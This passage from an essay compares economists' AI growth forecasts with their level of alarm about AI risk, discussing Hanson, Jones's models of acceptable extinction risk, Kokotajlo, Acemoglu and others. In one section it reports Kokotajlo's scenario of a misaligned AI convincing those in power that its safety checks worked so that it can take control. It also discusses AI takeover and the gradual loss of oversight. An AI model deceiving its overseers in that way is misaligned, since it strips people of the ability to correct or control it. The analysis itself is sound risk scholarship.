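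Hanson is a weaker test case than Erdil and Besiroglu because someone who expects a boom in 2250 has an obvious reason not to worry today. But most of Hanson's argument would apply equally to a transition that began next year.

The argument depends heavily on humans keeping their property. An owner who loses 20% of the profits to an AI manager is well off only while courts and police enforce the owner's claim to the other 80%, and AI systems may also run the courts and police by then. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* gives a historical reason to doubt that competition would protect people. European empires fought one another constantly and still conquered most of the world.

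Hanson also disagrees with people alarmed about AI over what would count as a catastrophe. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares' reasoning would condemn any descendants whose values had changed, including human ones. He had earlier suggested, in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Hanson, 2023), that some fear of AI is prejudice against "a metal mind". Two people could therefore both expect AI systems to run nearly everything, but disagree about whether that would be a disaster. Hanson does worry about civilisation in general. Faggella's interview with him, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, centres on his warning that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made civilisations robust.

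### Charles Jones and the broken link

Charles Jones supplies much of the theory behind slow forecasts. In the model he built with Tonetti, weak links delay any explosion in growth for decades. In his 2026 essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones adds that the same weak links may speed up the risks, because somebody who damages a single link can do great harm. His example is a criminal who uses an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

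An economy can lose more when one task is disrupted than it gains when that task is vastly improved. Suppose output depends on ten equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If AI makes one task infinitely productive, output rises by 11%. If an attack cuts one task to a tenth of its normal level, and workers can't move from other tasks to help, output falls by 47%. Payments are a plausible example, because a stocked shop with willing customers can't sell much if its card readers and bank stop working.

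The harms also come sooner than the large gains, because firms have to automate nearly all the links to get those gains, whereas an attacker needs one good tool and one weak target. The blog Future Economist, reporting on a lecture Jones gave in Berkeley, sums this up as "delayed benefits, immediate harms". The slow organisations that Cowen expects to hold back growth could also be the easiest to attack. A hospital that takes five years to replace its software gains little from AI in that time and leaves old security holes open.

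Jones worries about both hacking and extinction. In slides from May 2026, he imagines someone using a future chatbot to design a virus deadlier than Ebola that causes no symptoms for three months. He notes that nuclear weapons have been manageable because few people have them. He also compares advanced AI to an alien spaceship approaching Earth, and repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question of how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves.

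Jones then asks how much it would be worth spending to reduce such risks. Economists often value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, this would justify spending about 5% of GDP every year, even for people who place no value on future generations. As a check, he estimates that the United States in effect gave up 4% of GDP to reduce a 0.3% risk of death from Covid.

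Jones admits that the calculation leaves out how effective the spending would be, and 5% of GDP would be wasted if the research achieved nothing. He thinks spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. He suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety work because AI companies don't bear the full cost of the risks they create.

Jones is a less extreme case than his place in the table suggests. One of his simulations with Tonetti ends in explosive growth, and he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He says only that the risk from AI is at least as large as the 0.3% from Covid, and he doesn't forecast extinction. That minimum is close to the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI. His alarm follows from how much there is to lose and how little people now spend on preventing a disaster,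 so it doesn't require a high probability of one.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Faster growth is also a reason to accept the dangers of AI, because it makes success more valuable. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking.

In his first model, AI raises incomes by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society chooses how long to run it. A year of life in the United States is worth roughly $250,000, about six times what the average person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra income. With these numbers, society should stop running the AI when the multiple reaches ten, the ratio of the 10% growth to the 1% risk.

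How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is one, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* quotes Jones calling this result surprising. If γ is two, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a 4% risk of extinction.

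The answer is also sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is five, which is below six, so society should never switch the AI on, even if γ is one.

In a second model, society takes the whole risk of extinction at once and in return gets faster growth forever. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. Jones published the results for 10% growth and infinite income, and the same formula gives the others.

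| How fast extra income loses value | 2.5% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 3.4% | 35% | 63% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 0.8% | 4.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 0.4% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Two people who both expect 10% growth can thus disagree about whether to accept a 10% risk of extinction. The person in the top row would accept it, and the person in the second row would refuse. In the lower two rows, raising growth from 10% to 30% hardly changes the answer.

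This is because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above one. With γ at two, even infinite income makes life only a sixth better than it is now. If incomes would otherwise never grow, that improvement would justify a risk of about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% would eventually bring much of it anyway, which lowers the justifiable risk to 7%.

Longer life makes far more difference. In the last column, AI also cures enough diseases to halve the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, raising average lifespan from 100 years to 200. Someone with a γ of two would then accept a 29% risk instead of 4.9%. Extra years don't lose value the way extra money does, and they can be weighed directly against the years that extinction would take. With the death rate halved, the formula gives an acceptable risk of 26% even if growth reaches only 2.5%. A person who shares Cowen's growth forecast but expects great medical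 progress should therefore accept much more danger than one who expects a boom and no new cures.

These figures are about which risks are worth taking, and Jones doesn't estimate the actual risk. His model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse, because nobody would be left to recover, so they would accept less risk than the table allows. The model also leaves out the option of waiting. If a few years of safety research could halve the danger, it might be best to delay AI even when the present risk is below the limit.

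### Losing control before the boom

Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2020 that economic growth might give no warning. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger. Both a boom and a loss of control would result from better AI, but they might require different abilities and take different amounts of time.

In one of his scenarios, a human-level AI system costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. No company would use it to replace an accountant, so it would barely affect GDP. But a year of continuous thought would cost about $88 million, which a government could easily afford if the system were good at politics or military planning. Power can also change hands faster than an economy grows. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and factories take years to design and build.

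In Kokotajlo's view, an AI system with bad aims might not need to fight. It might only have to convince those in power that its safety checks had worked and that anyone asking for more checks was paranoid, as plenty of respected humans would already be saying. In another scenario, rival superpowers keep their best AI secret, so it never gets used in the economy.

His historical example is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. An observer who waited for GDP to accelerate would have noticed the change about 150 years too late.

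Kokotajlo argues that low growth in a given year is poor evidence of safety in that year, though he calls his arguments inconclusive and warns against relying on the analogy. He still expects a boom eventually, and imagines growth jumping from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a bottleneck that could itself be dangerous. AI systems can produce work much faster than people can check it. If firms wait for the checks, output grows slowly. If they skip them, measured output grows fast, but hidden errors and unwanted behaviour build up and people gradually lose control of what the economy does. The shortage of checkers could get worse, because beginners learn to check work by doing it, and firms are automating beginners' work. In this account, fast growth and danger do rise together, because both come from skipping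 the checks.

Daron Acemoglu, whose growth forecast is among the lowest, has a different kind of concern. Jones cites a paper in which Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that it can be best to delay a transformative technology if its harms are hard to reverse. For example, a city that lets AI run its water supply and dismisses its engineers can't quickly go back if the system fails. If the city waited, it would give up some savings but could learn from other cities' mistakes. The smaller the savings, the less it loses by waiting, so a low growth forecast can be a reason for more caution. The table leaves Acemoglu out because this reasoning applies to any lasting damage and doesn't show that he fears extinction.

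### Is explosive growth necessary or sufficient for alarm?

Besiroglu, Erdil and Hanson forecast explosive growth and believe that machines will eventually do nearly all work, yet they are relatively calm about AI. Neither view is therefore enough to cause alarm. The three disagree with Karnofsky about whether AI systems will develop aims that conflict with human life, and whether people will be able to correct mistakes along the way.

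A forecast of explosive growth isn't necessary for alarm either. Jones's scenarios of a hacker or a home-made virus require only an AI system that is excellent at one thing, and such a system could exist while GDP grew by 2%. Fear of a takeover may well require believing that AI could one day cause explosive growth, since someone convinced that AI will always be a modest tool, like a better spreadsheet, would have little reason to fear that it will seize power. But that fear doesn't require the growth to happen. Jones and Kokotajlo both accept that AI could eventually transform the economy, but they think danger could come first.

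A growth forecast can also raise or lower a person's alarm without determining it. Fast growth leaves less time to react, but it also brings more wealth and perhaps longer lives. Which effect is stronger varies from person to person, and for someone near the top row of Jones's table, a higher growth forecast is a strong argument for going ahead.

### Other explanations for the difference

The best-supported alternative explanation is that the two communities trust different kinds of evidence. Hanson expects the future to resemble past transitions, so he predicts both enormous growth and tolerable danger. Barnett and his co-authors say that Yudkowsky and Soares' method has more in common with theology than with science. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of AI doom with the work of John Graunt, who used London's death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every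 100 children died before age six. Anyone with the same records could check Graunt's figure, but no such records exist for extinction by AI.

This fits the sceptics of the 2023 forecasting project, who also distrusted long theoretical arguments. It fits Erdil and Besiroglu less well, because their case for explosive growth is a theoretical argument about something that has never happened, and they had no data for some of its most important steps. They might answer that economists have tested parts of growth theory against history, while nobody has tested a theory of what goals superintelligent machines would have. That is a fair distinction, but it would mean they object only to untested theory.

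Professional training may partly explain why people differ in what they find believable. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that many economists are unmoved by existential risk because they have little sense of how much power is hidden in the physical world. Before anyone understood nuclear physics, a bomb made by pushing two lumps of metal together would have sounded absurd. He adds that physicists often have poor intuitions about scarcity. His suggestion is plausible but rests on his own impressions, and Jones and Growiec, both economists, are exceptions.

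People who have watched regulators block housing and energy projects often distrust government. Hanson says that fear of nuclear accidents led to rules that have for seventy years kept nuclear power from achieving most of its potential, and he worries that slowing AI would require a dangerous amount of central control. This distrust explains well why someone would oppose a pause, but not why they think disaster unlikely, unless dislike of the remedy affects their judgement of the danger. Hanson's arguments about competition and testing don't depend on distrust of regulators.

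Effective altruists often give great weight to people who may live thousands of years from now. In Jones's model, this concern can support either caution or haste. For someone with γ at two who is offered infinite income, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7% to 3%, because extinction would then seem worse. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. Alarm doesn't require concern for the distant future, since Jones's argument for spending 5% of GDP counts only people alive today.

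Group loyalty is the hardest explanation to test. Future Economist reports that hardly any economists with doctorates came to Jones's Berkeley lecture, part of a series on AI risk, although he is a leading growth theorist. This suggests that the two groups rarely hear each other's arguments, but the economists may also have stayed away because the subject didn't interest them. Hanson and Cowen work at the same university and are both calm about AI, although they disagree enormously about growth. One would expect this if colleagues influenced each other's level of worry, or if the university tended to hire people who thought alike.

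The founders of Mechanize are evidence against the idea that loyalty decides such questions. Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for their research on explosive growth, and they worked among people who took AI risk very seriously, so loyalty should have kept them alarmed. Instead they started a company to speed up automation, and *You Better Mechanize* records the sceptical response from people who fear that AI might kill everyone. They now have a commercial reason to keep their views, because their company will do better if the public isn't afraid of automation.
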